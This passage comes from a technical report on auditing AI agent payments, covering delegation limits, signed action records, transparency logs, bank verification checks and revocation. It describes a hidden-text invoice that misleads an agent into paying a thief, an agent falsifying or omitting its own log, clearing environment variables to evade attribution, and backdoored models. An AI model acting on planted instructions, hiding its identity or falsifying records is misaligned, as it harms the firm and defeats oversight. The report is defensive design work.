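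A signed document that states such a limit can't keep the running total. GLEIF assigns that work to a separate policy engine, which checks each payment against current conditions, such as how much the agent has already spent. The limits field should therefore specify what counts towards the total, over what period, and who keeps the count. GLEIF identifies five possible operators for the engine, including the buyer's bank and the buyer itself, and notes that each has commercial reasons to want the role. The firm's bank is the better choice for this limit because it sees every payment from the account and a compromised agent can't alter the bank's total.

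### Passing authority to sub-agents

The payment agent may give parts of its work to other agents. At each hand-over, the sub-agent may receive authority only for actions that the agent above it may also take.

| Holder | Permitted actions | Limit | Supplier | Valid for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment agent | Read orders, approve and send payments | 50,000 euros per invoice | Any on the list | Until 31 December |
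| Checking sub-agent | Read one order | No payments | This supplier | Ten minutes |
| Sending sub-agent | Send one payment | 48,000 euros | This supplier | Ten minutes |

When the sending sub-agent contacts the bank, it presents its own delegation, signed by the payment agent, and the payment agent's delegation, signed by the manager. The bank checks both signatures and compares the two delegations field by field. If the sub-agent's limit were 60,000 euros, the bank would reject its delegation even though the payment agent had signed it.

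Checking each sub-agent's limit against that of the agent above it can still miss an increase in the total. If the payment agent has 50,000 euros left for the month and gives two sub-agents a budget of 50,000 each, each budget is within the limit, but together the sub-agents can spend 100,000. The payment agent has to divide its budget between them, or both have to draw on one shared total.

Few systems today can check a long chain of hand-overs. Otsuka and colleagues found no widely deployed token format that carries a verifiable record of every hand-over. They also found that services lack a common vocabulary for permissions. If one service has a permission called "payments:write" and another has one called "approve-invoice", software can't tell which is broader.

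*Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026), an individual draft, attributes part of the problem to existing tokens being designed for a single organisation and only a few hand-overs. AP2 leaves delegation between agents for later, and GLEIF has not decided whether holders of a mandate credential should be able to pass it on. For now, the firm should keep its sub-agents under one authorisation server and have that server issue each narrower token.

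### A misled agent with valid authority

Suppose the 48,000-euro invoice contains a false notice, in hidden text, that the supplier has changed banks and has a new account number. The agent acts on it and sends the money to a thief. The agent is genuine and uses its own key, the delegation is valid, and the amount is below the cap.

Engineers call this a confused deputy, meaning a program tricked into misusing its legitimate powers. Otsuka and colleagues note that OAuth confirms that a token is valid and covers the type of request, but doesn't prevent this misuse. Keeping the credentials away from the model, as AIMS requires, doesn't help either. The agent's own software signs whatever payment the model requests, so the thief never needs to see the agent's key.

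Narrower authority reduces the damage. If the limits field lists each supplier's account number, and only staff can change the list, a payment to the new account is outside the delegation, so the bank can reject it. The agent could still pay a listed supplier for goods nobody ordered, but the money would go to a known company, and the firm could try to recover it.

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Otsuka and colleagues warned in April 2026 that an agent that logs in to an MCP server gains access to every tool the server offers, and that a tool call has no verifiable link to the consent behind it. A July revision made six refinements to how MCP uses OAuth, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*. Whatever version it uses, the firm can put the payment tool on a separate server so that an agent that only reads invoices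 can't reach it.

### Authorised, lawful and legitimate

An act is authorised if someone with the power to permit it did so, and the act stayed within the limits they set. It is lawful if it breaks no law. It is legitimate, in the sense used here, if the people involved also used their powers properly and for the purpose they were given. These can come apart:

| Payment | Authorised | Lawful | Legitimate |
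|---|---|---|---|
| 48,000 euros to a listed supplier that is under sanctions | Yes | No | No |
| 55,000 euros that the firm really owes, paid without the manager's review | No | Usually | Doubtful |
| Two payments of 30,000 euros for a bill split to avoid review | Yes, by the wording | Perhaps | No |

A legitimacy reference is strongest as evidence that an action was authorised. A verifier can compare the payment with the delegation and check the signatures, limits and expiry date. But proof of authorisation does not always settle who is liable, because in many legal systems a firm can be bound by an act it never authorised if it led the other party to believe that the agent had authority.

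Whether an action is legal depends on facts and rules outside the delegation. The reference can point to a policy that requires a check against sanctions lists, and the payment record can include the result, but neither proves that the payment was legal.

Writers disagree about how ready the law is for autonomous agents. Otsuka and colleagues argue that no jurisdiction has a liability framework for them. GLEIF cites the legal scholar Chris Reed, who considers existing law well equipped and stresses that users should delegate explicitly. Kech (2026), in *When AI agents transact, who stands behind them?*, takes a similar view but argues that there is no fast way to prove which organisation stands behind an agent. The two positions are compatible because a court can apply ordinary contract law to a payment without a special law for AI agents. A clear delegation would then be useful evidence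 for whichever side relied on it.

Legitimacy is the hardest of the three to show, despite the reference's name. An auditor can learn what the power was for from the purpose field, and whom to question from the approval field. To discover that someone split the bill, the auditor would have to compare the two invoices with the original order and ask who requested the change.

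## Writing and storing the record of an action

The action record ties the provider's signed response, the replay result and the manager's delegation to the money that left the firm's account. An auditor may read it a year later with no reason to trust the firm, so how the firm writes and stores the record matters as much as what it contains.

### Choosing the fields

No standard format exists yet. Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, an individual Internet-Draft, propose four types of record:

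- Interaction records cover what a person asked for or approved.
- Action records cover what the agent did to another system.
- Delegation records cover authority that one party passes to another.
- Authorization transition records cover changes in what the agent may do.

All four use an identifier that is passed along with each request. Kühlewind and Birkholz explain why with a flight booking. A user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that cannot be cancelled. The user can't tell from three unconnected logs which agent made the mistake, but a shared identifier lets an auditor line up the logs and find the step at which the request for a cheap flight was lost.

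The draft's sample action record, for adding an event to a calendar, contains the time, the agent, the user, the service, the operation, and the permission with its expiry time. It has no field for the model or the result. The draft allows a record to include attestation evidence, which could identify the model, and treats missing evidence as worth recording. A payment record should have explicit fields for the model and the result.

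| Field | Entry for the payment |
|---|---|
| Identifiers | This record, the whole task, and the event that led to this one |
| Time | When the recorder wrote the entry |
| Agent and principal | The agent's public key and the firm's LEI |
| Model | Hash of the quantised file, and of its lineage certificate |
| Request | Hash of everything the firm sent to the model |
| Inputs | Hashes of the invoice and the purchase order |
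| Action | Pay 48,000 euros to this account |
| Authority | Hash and address of the manager's delegation |
| Model evidence | The provider's signed response and the replay result |
| Outcome | The bank's signed receipt, added afterwards |

The action field should come from the tool call sent to the bank, not from the agent's description of it. If the firm sends the standing instructions and the tool list with every request, the hash in the request field also covers these parts of the configuration, and the provider has already signed that hash.

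### One exact sequence of bytes

A signature is valid only for the exact bytes that were signed. Two programs can record the same payment but produce different hashes because one puts the currency before the amount or writes 48000.0 instead of 48000. If an archive reads a signed record and saves it again with a different field order or number format, the signature will fail even though nobody has tampered with the record.

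The simplest remedy is to store the exact bytes that the recorder signed and never rewrite them. When two parties have to produce the same hash independently, as when the firm and the bank each hash the payment instruction, they also need a canonical form, a set of rules that allows only one way to write each record. The JSON Canonicalization Scheme, for example, sorts the field names, removes optional spaces and fixes how numbers appear. The parties still have to agree on units, and using whole cents (4,800,000) avoids disagreements about decimal places.

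The record should store large inputs as hashes. An invoice may run to many pages and contain bank details, while its SHA-256 hash takes 32 bytes and still identifies the exact file. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend hashing tool outputs too, and encrypting the full text for a particular auditor where a record has to include it. The firm must keep the originals, because a hash without its file shows only that some file existed. It must also hash short inputs, such as the manager's name in the delegation, together with a random value so that nobody can guess them from the hash.

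### Before and after the payment

The firm can record a payment the way databases have long handled changes, by noting it beforehand and confirming it afterwards. If the recorder writes its entry only after the payment, a crash between the two leaves the payment unrecorded, and if it writes only beforehand, the entry doesn't show whether the payment went through.

1. The recorder signs an intent entry that contains every field except the outcome.
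2. It sends the entry's hash to a transparency log and gets a receipt.
3. The agent's software sends the payment instruction to the bank with the hash of the intent entry.
4. The bank pays and returns a signed receipt that contains the same hash, the amount, the account and the time.
5. The recorder signs an outcome entry that links the intent entry to the bank's receipt.

If an intent entry has no recorded outcome, an investigator has reason to ask the bank what happened. A bank receipt with no intent entry is more alarming because it means a payment bypassed the recorder.

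Waiting for the log to register a record causes a short delay, and the firm has to decide what the agent does when the log is unavailable. Kühlewind and Birkholz want consequential records registered before they leave the environment that produced them, or as soon as the network permits. If the log is unavailable, the agent should wait before making a payment of 48,000 euros, but it can read an order and register the entry later.

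The bank's receipt is the best evidence for the effect field of the payment record, because it comes from the party that moved the money and the firm could not have forged it without the bank's key. But the firm has a receipt only if the bank cooperates by issuing one. Kühlewind and Birkholz list a service that refuses to record what happened among the problems their architecture does not solve.

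### If the agent keeps its own log

An agent's own log is useful for finding bugs, but it is poor evidence about the agent, because whatever misled the agent also affects the log. In the invoice example, the agent accepted the hidden text about a new bank account as genuine, so it would log a routine payment to an updated account. An attacker who controlled the agent could leave the payment out of the log or sign a false entry with the agent's genuine key. Kühlewind and Birkholz conclude that an agent that records itself can produce useful data but cannot, on its own, give a third party evidence that the operator is unable to disown.

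A separate recorder avoids much of this. It sits between the agent and the bank, copies each call as it passes, and signs the copy with a key that the agent cannot access. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want the receiving service to log the request as received, so that an auditor can compare two independent versions.

But the firm runs the recorder as well as the agent, so a dishonest manager with enough access could alter both. Someone outside the firm, such as an independent audit service, therefore needs to hold a copy of the records, or at least a hash of them. Kühlewind and Birkholz also describe a simpler arrangement in which each agent sends its records over the existing connection to a store run by the agent it is dealing with. They note that this requires more trust in the agents' operators than an independent store would.

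### Hash chains and Merkle trees

In a hash chain, each entry contains the hash of the entry before it. If someone changes entry 500, its hash no longer matches the one stored in entry 501. Updating the stored hash changes entry 501's own hash, which then no longer matches the one in entry 502, and so on to the end of the log. Someone who controls the whole log can recompute all the later hashes, so the chain protects only the entries up to the latest hash that an outsider holds. The firm could send its newest hash to the auditor every evening, so that an entry could be changed unnoticed only on the day it was written.

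Hash chains are simple to build but inefficient for proving that one entry belongs to a large log. The verifier has to recompute every link from that entry to the latest hash. For an entry halfway through a log of a billion entries, the verifier needs 500 million hashes of 32 bytes each, or 16 gigabytes.

A Merkle tree, which combines hashes in pairs until one root remains, makes the proof much shorter. In a log of four entries, A, B, C and D, the software hashes each entry, combines A's hash with B's and C's with D's, and combines the results into the root. To prove that C is in the log, the operator supplies only D's hash and the combined hash of A and B. The verifier hashes C, combines that hash with D's, combines the result with the hash of A and B, and checks that the final hash equals the root.

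Each further hash in the proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so 30 hashes are enough for

2<sup>30</sup> = 1,073,741,824

entries. A proof that the payment's record is among a billion therefore takes about 30 × 32 = 960 bytes, which is under 1 kilobyte. The verifier also needs the entry's position and the root, which the log's operator signs. With a similar proof, the operator can show that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, so an auditor who kept yesterday's root can confirm that the log has only grown.

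### Missing and false entries

A transparency log cannot detect an event that nobody entered. If the agent's software paid an invoice without going through the recorder, every proof from the log would still be valid. A gap in the serial numbers, such as between entries 411 and 413, shows that an entry is missing, but a payment that bypassed the recorder never received a number. The auditor therefore has to compare the log with a separate record. For payments, the bank statement shows every transfer. If it has 412 transfers and the log has 411 payments, the auditor has to account for the extra one. For other actions, such as reading a confidential file, there may be no second record.

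The log cannot detect a false entry either, such as one that names the wrong supplier.

An operator could also show the auditor one tree and the bank another. Each tree would look consistent, and the auditor and the bank would discover the difference only by comparing roots. Kühlewind and Birkholz advise anyone who needs protection against a compromised log to register records with several logs and check that they agree.

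### SCITT and its many agent formats

SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is the IETF's general design for such logs. The issuer of a statement signs it and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks that the statement meets its registration policy, adds it to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof that the entry is there. The last draft of *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2025) compares registration to notarisation. Like a notary, the service confirms who signed a statement and when, but doesn't vouch for its contents. The IETF published the final text in June 2026 as a proposed standard, the first level of its standards track.

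SCITT accepts statements about anything, so whoever writes an agent's record decides what it contains. IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* listed 39 related documents in late November 2026, and 15 of them have "agent" in the title. They include an "Open Action Record", an "Agent Action Capsule", a profile for "AI-Agent Action Receipts" and another for "Agent Execution Evidence". One draft adds claims about the model and the hardware to the capsules, which is close to what the payment record needs. Another, on attested agent payments, is now a two-page notice that its author has discontinued it. A firm that adopted any of these today would be guessing which will last. It would be safer to keep its own fields and sign them in SCITT's standard envelope, so that it can convert later records without changing its log.

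Little is known about how well such records work in daily use. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of mechanisms such as audit logs and provenance records. Many proposed designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic production settings.

### Media files, cloud logs and AI-written code

Content Credentials already use a signed record format, the C2PA manifest. A camera or an editing program makes a list of statements about a file, such as "a generative model made this image", adds a hash of the content and signs the result. When someone edits the image, the new manifest can include the old one, so the file carries its history. Action records can be nested in the same way, but a payment leaves no file to attach a manifest to. Anyone can also strip the manifest from an image, so a missing manifest doesn't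 prove anything about how the image was made.

Cloud providers log their customers' actions, and some of these logs can now distinguish an agent's actions from those of the person it works for. *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation* (Steele, 2026) demonstrates this for CloudTrail, the activity log of Amazon Web Services (AWS). Coding agents usually set variables that identify them to the programs they start, and Claude Code sets one that contains its session number. Steele's tool runs on an engineer's laptop, where it looks for these variables and sends what it finds to an identity server. The server puts the agent's name and session into a signed token, and AWS copies them into the log. Staff can then trace an action, such as the deletion of a storage folder, to a specific conversation with an agent.

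The laptop's operating system can certify that the request came from an unaltered copy of Steele's tool, so an agent can't just send the server a false answer. But an agent could hide by clearing the variables before starting the tool, and the log would then show only the engineer. The token's signature therefore protects information that depends on the agent leaving those variables in place. Steele calls the detection best-effort and intends it for operations, not for locking agents out. AWS can separately sign hourly digests of the log, each linked to the one before, if the customer turns this on.

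Labels for AI-written code are simpler still. The Linux kernel's guidelines ask contributors to add an "Assisted-by" line that names the AI tool and model version. They forbid AI agents to add a "Signed-off-by" line, which a person uses to certify that they have the right to submit the code. That line is plain text, not a digital signature. Agent Trace, a draft format from the coding-tool company Cursor, records more detail by linking ranges of lines to the model and conversation that produced them. A contributor can leave out an "Assisted-by" line or an Agent Trace record, or get it wrong. Digitally signing the commit would show who submitted the label, but most commits are unsigned.

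| Practice | What it records | Signature |
|---|---|---|
| C2PA manifest | Origin and edits of a media file | Yes, by the program or device that made it |
| SCITT | Any statement | Yes, by the issuer, and by the log on its receipt |
| CloudTrail with Steele's tool | A cloud action, the user, the agent and its session | On the identity token, and optionally on the log's digests |
| Linux "Assisted-by" line | AI tool and model version | None of its own |
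| Agent Trace | Which lines came from which model | None of its own |

Only SCITT and the cloud log suit actions such as payments, and neither has an agreed field for the authority behind the action.

### The AUDIT session of November 2026

An attempt to agree on common records is under way at the IETF. In May 2026, Kühlewind requested a session that would lead to a working group, in *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026). Kühlewind argued that logs, tracing systems and authorisation tools each capture part of what an agent does, but that nobody can reliably connect the parts across organisations. The proposal included a new data model for records and extensions to HTTP, the web's main protocol, to carry identifiers with each web request. The IETF declined the session request on 6 July.

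The IETF held a "Birds of a Feather" session on AUDIT, a format it uses for initial discussions of a topic, at its San Francisco meeting from 14 to 20 November. The agenda excluded presentations of particular solutions. It allotted 15 of the 90 minutes to use cases, including cloud provisioning in large companies, and 30 to open discussion of the scope and a draft charter. The IETF does not appear to have published minutes or a decision yet. *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* (Flanagan, 2026) mentions the session in its account of the meeting but reports no result. For now, the firm and its bank have to agree on a record format between themselves.

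### What records reveal about people

Flanagan's main worry about these schemes is privacy. A browsing history might show that someone visited several airline websites, while an agent's instructions might show that the person needs a flight that accommodates a medical condition, costs less than a certain sum and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. Records of intent and delegation are useful to auditors because they contain this kind of detail. If the same identifier appears at every service, someone could also link a person's activities across them.

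Even a record with no readable content reveals some information. Kühlewind and Birkholz point out that an identifier passed between companies reveals that a larger task exists and roughly how big it is, and that the chain of delegation reveals who took part earlier. Registering only a hash still reveals that something happened and when, so a competitor who could read the log might count the firm's payments each month.

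Several measures reduce the exposure, and each makes an investigation harder.

| Measure | What it hides | Cost to an investigator |
|---|---|---|
| Selective disclosure | Fields the reader doesn't need | Has to know what to ask for, and get the firm or a court to release it |
| A separate identifier for each service | Links between a person's activities | Cannot connect two services' records without the firm's list |
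| Registering records in batches | The number and timing of actions | Has no outside evidence for changes made before registration |
| Deleting content after a set period | Old prompts, invoices and conversations | Can confirm that a record existed, but not what the agent read |

The firm already used selective disclosure to hide the manager's name. It could also use it to show the bank the amount, the account and the authority, but not the agent's reasoning or the purchase order. An investigator can tell that hidden fields exist because their hashes are in the signed list. But if the firm has lost the random value for a field, nobody can prove what that field contained, so a firm with something to hide might lose one deliberately.

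With separate identifiers, the agent uses one name with the bank and a different one with each supplier's website. Two suppliers who notice odd orders then can't tell that the orders came from the same agent. An investigator needs the list that connects the names, but the firm that holds it may be the suspect. Kühlewind and Birkholz suggest encrypting a common identifier so that only chosen auditors can read it. Investigators then don't need the firm's list, but the firm must choose the auditors in advance. These measures do little to hide the firm from its own bank, which must know whose account it is debiting. They matter more for a private person whose agent books travel, medical appointments and job interviews.

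Batching conflicts with registering an intent entry before each payment, so the firm could register large payments one at a time and batch the day's minor actions under a single root.

A log that nobody can shorten needs to hold only hashes, so the firm can still delete the data behind them. If it deletes an invoice together with the random value hashed with it, nobody can recover or guess the contents from what remains. The difficulty is choosing how long to keep each kind of record. If the firm deletes invoices after two years and an auditor first suspects bill-splitting in the third, the remaining records will show two payments of 30,000 euros under a valid delegation, but not that both were for the same machine. The firm should therefore keep invoices for as long as someone could still dispute them. It should keep the short action records, the delegations and the bank's receipts longer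 than the prompts and conversations, which expose the most about people. The law sets a minimum period for some systems.

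## Deciding whether to accept an action, and withdrawing trust later

When the instruction to pay 48,000 euros reaches the bank, two fields of the payment record are still empty. The effect field stays empty until the payment is made. The standing field should state whether anyone has revoked the model, the keys or the authority, which can change by the minute. The bank's software has to fill in the standing field and then make the payment, hold it for a person to review, or refuse it.

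### The bank's checks, in order

1. Read the record strictly, and refuse it if a field is absent, appears twice or has the wrong format. The firm may state that a piece of evidence is unavailable, but it may not leave the field out.
2. Check every signature, and check that each signer is the party the bank trusts for that statement.
3. Match the model. The hash in the provider's signed response must be the last one in the lineage certificate and must be on the list of models that the firm has approved for payments.
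4. Weigh the evidence of execution. Look for the auditor's signed replay result or a report from trusted hardware.
5. Compare the payment with the manager's delegation: the agent's key, the action, the amount, the supplier, the account number and the running total.
6. Check that the record is recent and that its identifier is new.
7. Ask whether anyone has withdrawn the keys, the model or the delegation.
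8. Decide, and sign a receipt that gives the decision and the reason. AP2 similarly requires a verifier to return an error receipt when a check fails.

Strict reading matters because two programs can interpret the same text differently. *PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) gives the example of a web address in which a browser and a standard parser identify different hosts. If a payment record contained two "amount" fields, the bank's checker might read 48,000 from the first while its payment system read 480,000 from the second.

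A valid signature supports only the claims its signer is in a position to make. Koch proposes that the software reject evidence used for a claim its source can't establish, such as a software test offered as proof that a person approved a release. Here, the provider can vouch for the model's output but not for the manager's approval.

The approved list works because the firm has its own model file and can give the bank a hash of it. Customers of hosted models usually have only the model's name. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) reviewed what providers and hosts publish and found no provider or host that lets an outsider verify that the model it serves is the one its safety documents describe. If the bank approved hosted models by name, it would therefore also approve whatever the provider later serves under the same name.

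Even with a running total, two requests can each pass the limit check if they arrive together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a fix: an agent reserves a purchase before making it. The bank should likewise deduct the 48,000 euros from the running total as part of the limit check, and add it back if the payment fails.

*Zero-Trust Runtime Verification for Agentic Payment Protocols* (Lan, Kaul and colleagues, 2026) describes a verifier that checks an identifier and marks it as used in a single step, so two copies of a payment can't both pass. It also compares the task, agent and merchant with those in the signed mandate. In simulation, it stopped every attempt to reuse or redirect a mandate, while a verifier that checked only signatures and expiry stopped none. The checks took about 3.8 milliseconds at 10,000 transactions a second.

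### One valid payment and three faults

| Check | No fault | Unlisted model | Record sent twice | Delegation withdrawn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Signatures and signers | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Model | Pass | **Fail** | Pass | Pass |
| Execution | Pass | Not run | Pass | Pass |
| Authority and limits | Pass | Not run | Pass | Pass |
| Freshness and reuse | Pass | Not run | **Fail** | Pass |
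| Revocation | Pass | Not run | Not run | **Fail** |
| Decision | Pay | Hold | Refuse | Refuse |

In the run without a fault, the amount is below the cap, the account is on the supplier's list, and the firm has paid this supplier nothing else in the past 30 days. The bank pays, and its receipt goes into the effect field.

A model may be unlisted for an innocent reason. The firm may have quantised its model again and forgotten to send the bank the new hash, or the provider may have switched models. The software can't determine the reason, so a member of staff should call the firm.

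In the third case, someone sends the bank a second copy of the record two minutes after the payment. The signatures are genuine and the record is recent, but the bank has already accepted a record with the same identifier. This example assumes the delegation has no 30-day total, because with one, the copy would fail the limit check first.

In the last case, the manager has already withdrawn the delegation. The delegation is genuine and unexpired, and its limit covers the payment, so only the revocation check stops the payment.

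The software needs to check a held payment again before releasing it, because the manager might withdraw the delegation in the meantime. Koch wants software to recheck authority and revocation immediately before any consequential action. Other designs allow more than three decisions. In *Autonomous Action Runtime Management(AARM)* (2026), the software can allow, deny, modify or defer an action, or ask for stronger approval.

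### If evidence is missing

Suppose the auditor's server is down and the record arrives without a replay result. The bank can pay anyway, hold the payment or refuse it, and the best choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The figures here are illustrative and count the bank's and the firm's losses together:

- A bad payment loses the full 48,000 euros.
- Holding a payment costs 60 euros in staff time and delay, and the reviewer catches 90 per cent of bad payments.
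- Refusing a good payment costs 600 euros in late fees and trouble with the supplier.

If p is the chance that the payment is bad, the expected losses are

Pay: 48,000p

Hold: 60 + 0.1 × 48,000p = 60 + 4,800p

Refuse: 600(1 − p)

| Chance that the payment is bad | Pay | Hold | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | **48 euros** | 65 euros | 599 euros |
| 1% | 480 euros | **108 euros** | 594 euros |
| 20% | 9,600 euros | 1,020 euros | **480 euros** |

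With these inputs, paying is cheapest when the chance of fraud is below about 0.14 per cent, refusing is cheapest above 10 per cent, and holding is cheapest in between. For a 200-euro invoice with a 1 per cent chance of fraud, paying has an expected loss of 2 euros and holding costs about 60, so the bank should pay.

Estimating p is the hard part. Evidence can be missing by accident, but an attacker can also remove it, so p should be higher for an incomplete record than for an average payment. An attacker who learns that the bank pays small invoices without a replay result could send hundreds of them, so the bank should also cap the total it pays on incomplete records.

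Holding helps only if the reviewer examines each request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) warns that too many approval requests tire people out and lead them to grant broad standing permissions. If the reviewer approved everything, holding would cost 540 euros in the 1 per cent case, more than paying at once.

### Revoking keys, models and authority

If a thief steals the provider's signing key, the provider revokes it and starts using a new one. The bank then rejects new records signed with the old key, but it also has to decide whether to trust earlier ones. It can't rely on the date in a record, because a thief can write any date. A transparency log's receipt from before the theft is good evidence that a signature is genuine, as long as the provider knows roughly when the theft happened.

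To revoke a model version, the firm removes its hash from the approved list and tells the bank. The agent then has no approved model until the firm supplies another. Evidence on how well companies cope comes from ordinary retirements, where the provider announces a shutdown date. *When the Model Retires* (2026) studied open-source applications and found that 60 days' notice led mostly to late changes, with 25 times as many emergency fixes in the week after shutdown. With a year's notice, most developers changed models in time. Developers mentioned a set of tests for the new model in only 4 per cent of the changes. A safety recall might come with no notice, so the firm should keep a tested replacement ready.

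Withdrawing authority may not stop work already under way. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a controller that cancels a task, revokes its token and sees the agent's process end, but a message the agent had already put in another company's queue can still take effect. In the paper's tests, a scheduled action went through after a cancellation alone, and also after a revocation that only the issuer had recorded. It failed when the service responsible for carrying it out had a rule to reject anything under the old authority.

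The manager therefore needs the bank to check the delegation when it releases the money, not only when it queues the instruction. Zhu and Wang's system reports that the old authority can no longer have any effect, that it still can, or that this cannot be determined. The system never treats a lack of response as proof that everything has stopped.

### The cost of a cached status

Asking the firm before every payment whether the delegation has been revoked takes time, so the bank might store the answer and reuse it for five minutes. If the manager revokes the delegation just after the bank asks, the bank can keep accepting invalid approvals for almost five minutes. An agent that approves two invoices a minute could approve about ten in that time, worth up to 500,000 euros at the cap of 50,000 euros per invoice.

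In general, the number of bad actions is at most the agent's speed multiplied by how long the status stays in the cache. *The Bureaucracy of Speed* (Parakhin, 2026) simulated an agent that made 100 calls per tick, the simulation's unit of time. A credential that lasted 60 ticks allowed 6,000 calls after revocation. Sending the revocation immediately still allowed 500, because it took five ticks to arrive. A credential that had to be renewed after 50 uses allowed at most 50 calls, however fast the agent was.

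A limit on uses suits many small actions, such as reading orders. It is less useful for large payments, because a single bad payment can cost 50,000 euros, so the bank should ask for the current status each time. *Provable Authority* (2026) sets a separate maximum age for each item of evidence, depending on its source and the risk of the transaction. Under such a rule, the bank could accept a year-old lineage certificate but reject a revocation status that is more than a few seconds old.

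The bank also needs a rule for when the firm's status server doesn't respond. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) requires the software to refuse any action once the last known status is older than a fixed limit. This is safe, but it lets anyone who can take the server offline stop the firm's payments. Holding only large payments until they are confirmed by phone would be a reasonable compromise.

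The standing field should state where the bank got the status and when it checked, as *OpenAgenet* (2026) recommends for verification results. An entry for the payment might read "keys, model and delegation not revoked; firm's status server; 15:00:02". An auditor could then see what the bank knew when it paid, even if the firm revoked the delegation a minute later.

### Earlier payments after a recall

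Suppose the base model's publisher discovers a backdoor six months later and recalls the model. The firm uses its lineage certificates to identify the affected payment model, then searches by that model's hash for every payment it approved. At 10,000 invoices a year, that is about 5,000 payments.

The recall doesn't cancel those payments or make them unauthorised. The bank has moved the money, and the records still accurately show which model acted and under whose authority. The firm should keep the lineage certificate and mark it as naming a recalled model, because investigators use it to find the affected payments.

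The model's approval becomes weaker evidence that the firm owed the money. Replay results also lose much of their value, because a model with a backdoor gives the same bad answer when the auditor runs it again. Purchase orders, delivery notes and the bank's receipts keep their value because they don't depend on the model. Koch makes a similar distinction for engineering work, where a change of model can make an AI-assisted review out of date without affecting a verified record of how someone built the software.

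The firm could run all 5,000 invoices through a model from another family and have staff examine each disagreement, along with every payment above 10,000 euros. If the publisher has identified the input that triggers the backdoor, the firm should search for that input first.

### One unverifiable agent in a chain

The payment so far has involved one agent whose work an auditor can replay. Many workflows instead pass a task from a person through a series of agents, each working on the output of the one before. Zhou's Chain Verifiability Theorem states that if nobody can verify one agent's computation, nobody can verify that any later agent's output came from a legitimate computation starting with the person, even if each later agent's own step is fully repeatable.

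Agent v<sub>k</sub> could have run any model and passed on any output. Replaying v<sub>k+1</sub> shows that it processed its input correctly, but not that the input was what v<sub>k</sub>'s declared model would have produced. The same doubt applies to every later agent in the chain.

Suppose an outside company's agent reads the invoice and passes the amount and account number to the payment agent. The company offers neither replay nor hardware attestation. If its agent changes the account number, the payment agent will approve a payment to the wrong account, and the auditor's replay of the payment agent will still match the original run.

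The theorem is correct, but it follows almost directly from its definitions, and it concerns where an output came from, not whether it is right. The bank can compare the account number with the manager's list and the amount with an invoice that the supplier has signed. If both match, the bank can accept those two facts even though nobody can verify the reading agent. The lack of verification still matters for anything the bank can't check elsewhere, such as the agent's summary of a dispute about damaged goods.

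Ghosh's protocol, Proof-Carrying Messages, applies this idea to every message between agents. For example, an agent that claims a person approved a refund must attach a record from a log that it cannot write to. The receiving agent marks each claim as proven, unproven or failed, and never counts a claim as proven on the sender's word alone. In a test with 712 false messages, the protocol rejected 626 and accepted 76 with a warning that a claim was unproven. It wrongly accepted the other ten, which all cited real events that later changes had invalidated, such as a test passed before the code changed. Ordinary A2A, whose messages carry no such evidence, accepted all 712. Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and the results assume that the service keeping the log is honest.

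Zhou proposes repairing a chain by having a person check the unverifiable agent's output, running that agent on trusted hardware, or carrying out the step twice. Zhou also advises putting models with repeatable answers in the middle of a chain and less repeatable ones at the end, where no other agent depends on them.

Zhou assumes that the people and organisations in the chain are honest. If a thief's invoice misleads the agent that reads it, every replay will still match, even in a fully verifiable chain.

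### Judging the action or its origin

If the bank can check the amount and the account itself, it may not need to know which model or agent sent the instruction. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* states this objection as "do not trust an action because of its origin". A stolen key or a misled agent can produce a harmful action whose origin passes verification, as happened with the TanStack packages.

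Salfeld-Nebgen (2026), in *Governing Actions, Not Agents*, points out that hospitals don't monitor a doctor's reasoning before a prescription for a controlled drug. They require a patient record, a check for drug interactions and a valid licence, each from a separate source. Salfeld-Nebgen proposes the same for agents:

1. The agent declares what it wants to do. A central hub gives it a random identifier and a list of the facts it has to establish.
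2. The agent collects a signed statement of each fact from an independent source. Each statement contains the identifier and an expiry time.
3. The hub checks the signatures, the identifier, the expiry times and whether any statement is missing.
4. It applies a fixed policy to the facts, and refuses the action unless the policy permits it.
5. The hub then carries out the action itself or gives the agent a narrow permission to do so.

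To deploy code, for example, an agent might need signed statements that the tests passed, that two people approved the change and that a scan found no serious flaws. For the invoice, it might need statements from the purchasing system, the warehouse and the register of suppliers' accounts. An agent misled into requesting a payment to a thief couldn't forge the register's signature. Collecting the statements takes time, so Salfeld-Nebgen reserves the method for high-stakes actions.

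*Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* proposes attaching a mathematical proof that the action satisfies a written policy. It translates the policy into arithmetic in which 0 means true and any positive number means false. "x equals y" becomes (x − y)², "and" becomes addition, and "or" becomes multiplication. Take the policy that the amount must equal the invoice total and that the account must be number 7 or number 9:

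(amount − invoice)² + (account − 7)² × (account − 9)²

A payment of 48,000 euros to account 7 gives 0 + 0 × 4 = 0, so it complies. The same payment to account 8 gives 0 + 1 × 1 = 1, so it does not comply. A cryptographic proof can show that the result is 0 without revealing private data, such as the list of accounts. The proposal is not yet a working system, and the proof cannot show that the policy is good.

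*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) takes the idea furthest. It isolates the agent and requires a proof for every action. Its guarantees don't depend on the agent, so they hold even if someone has hijacked it.

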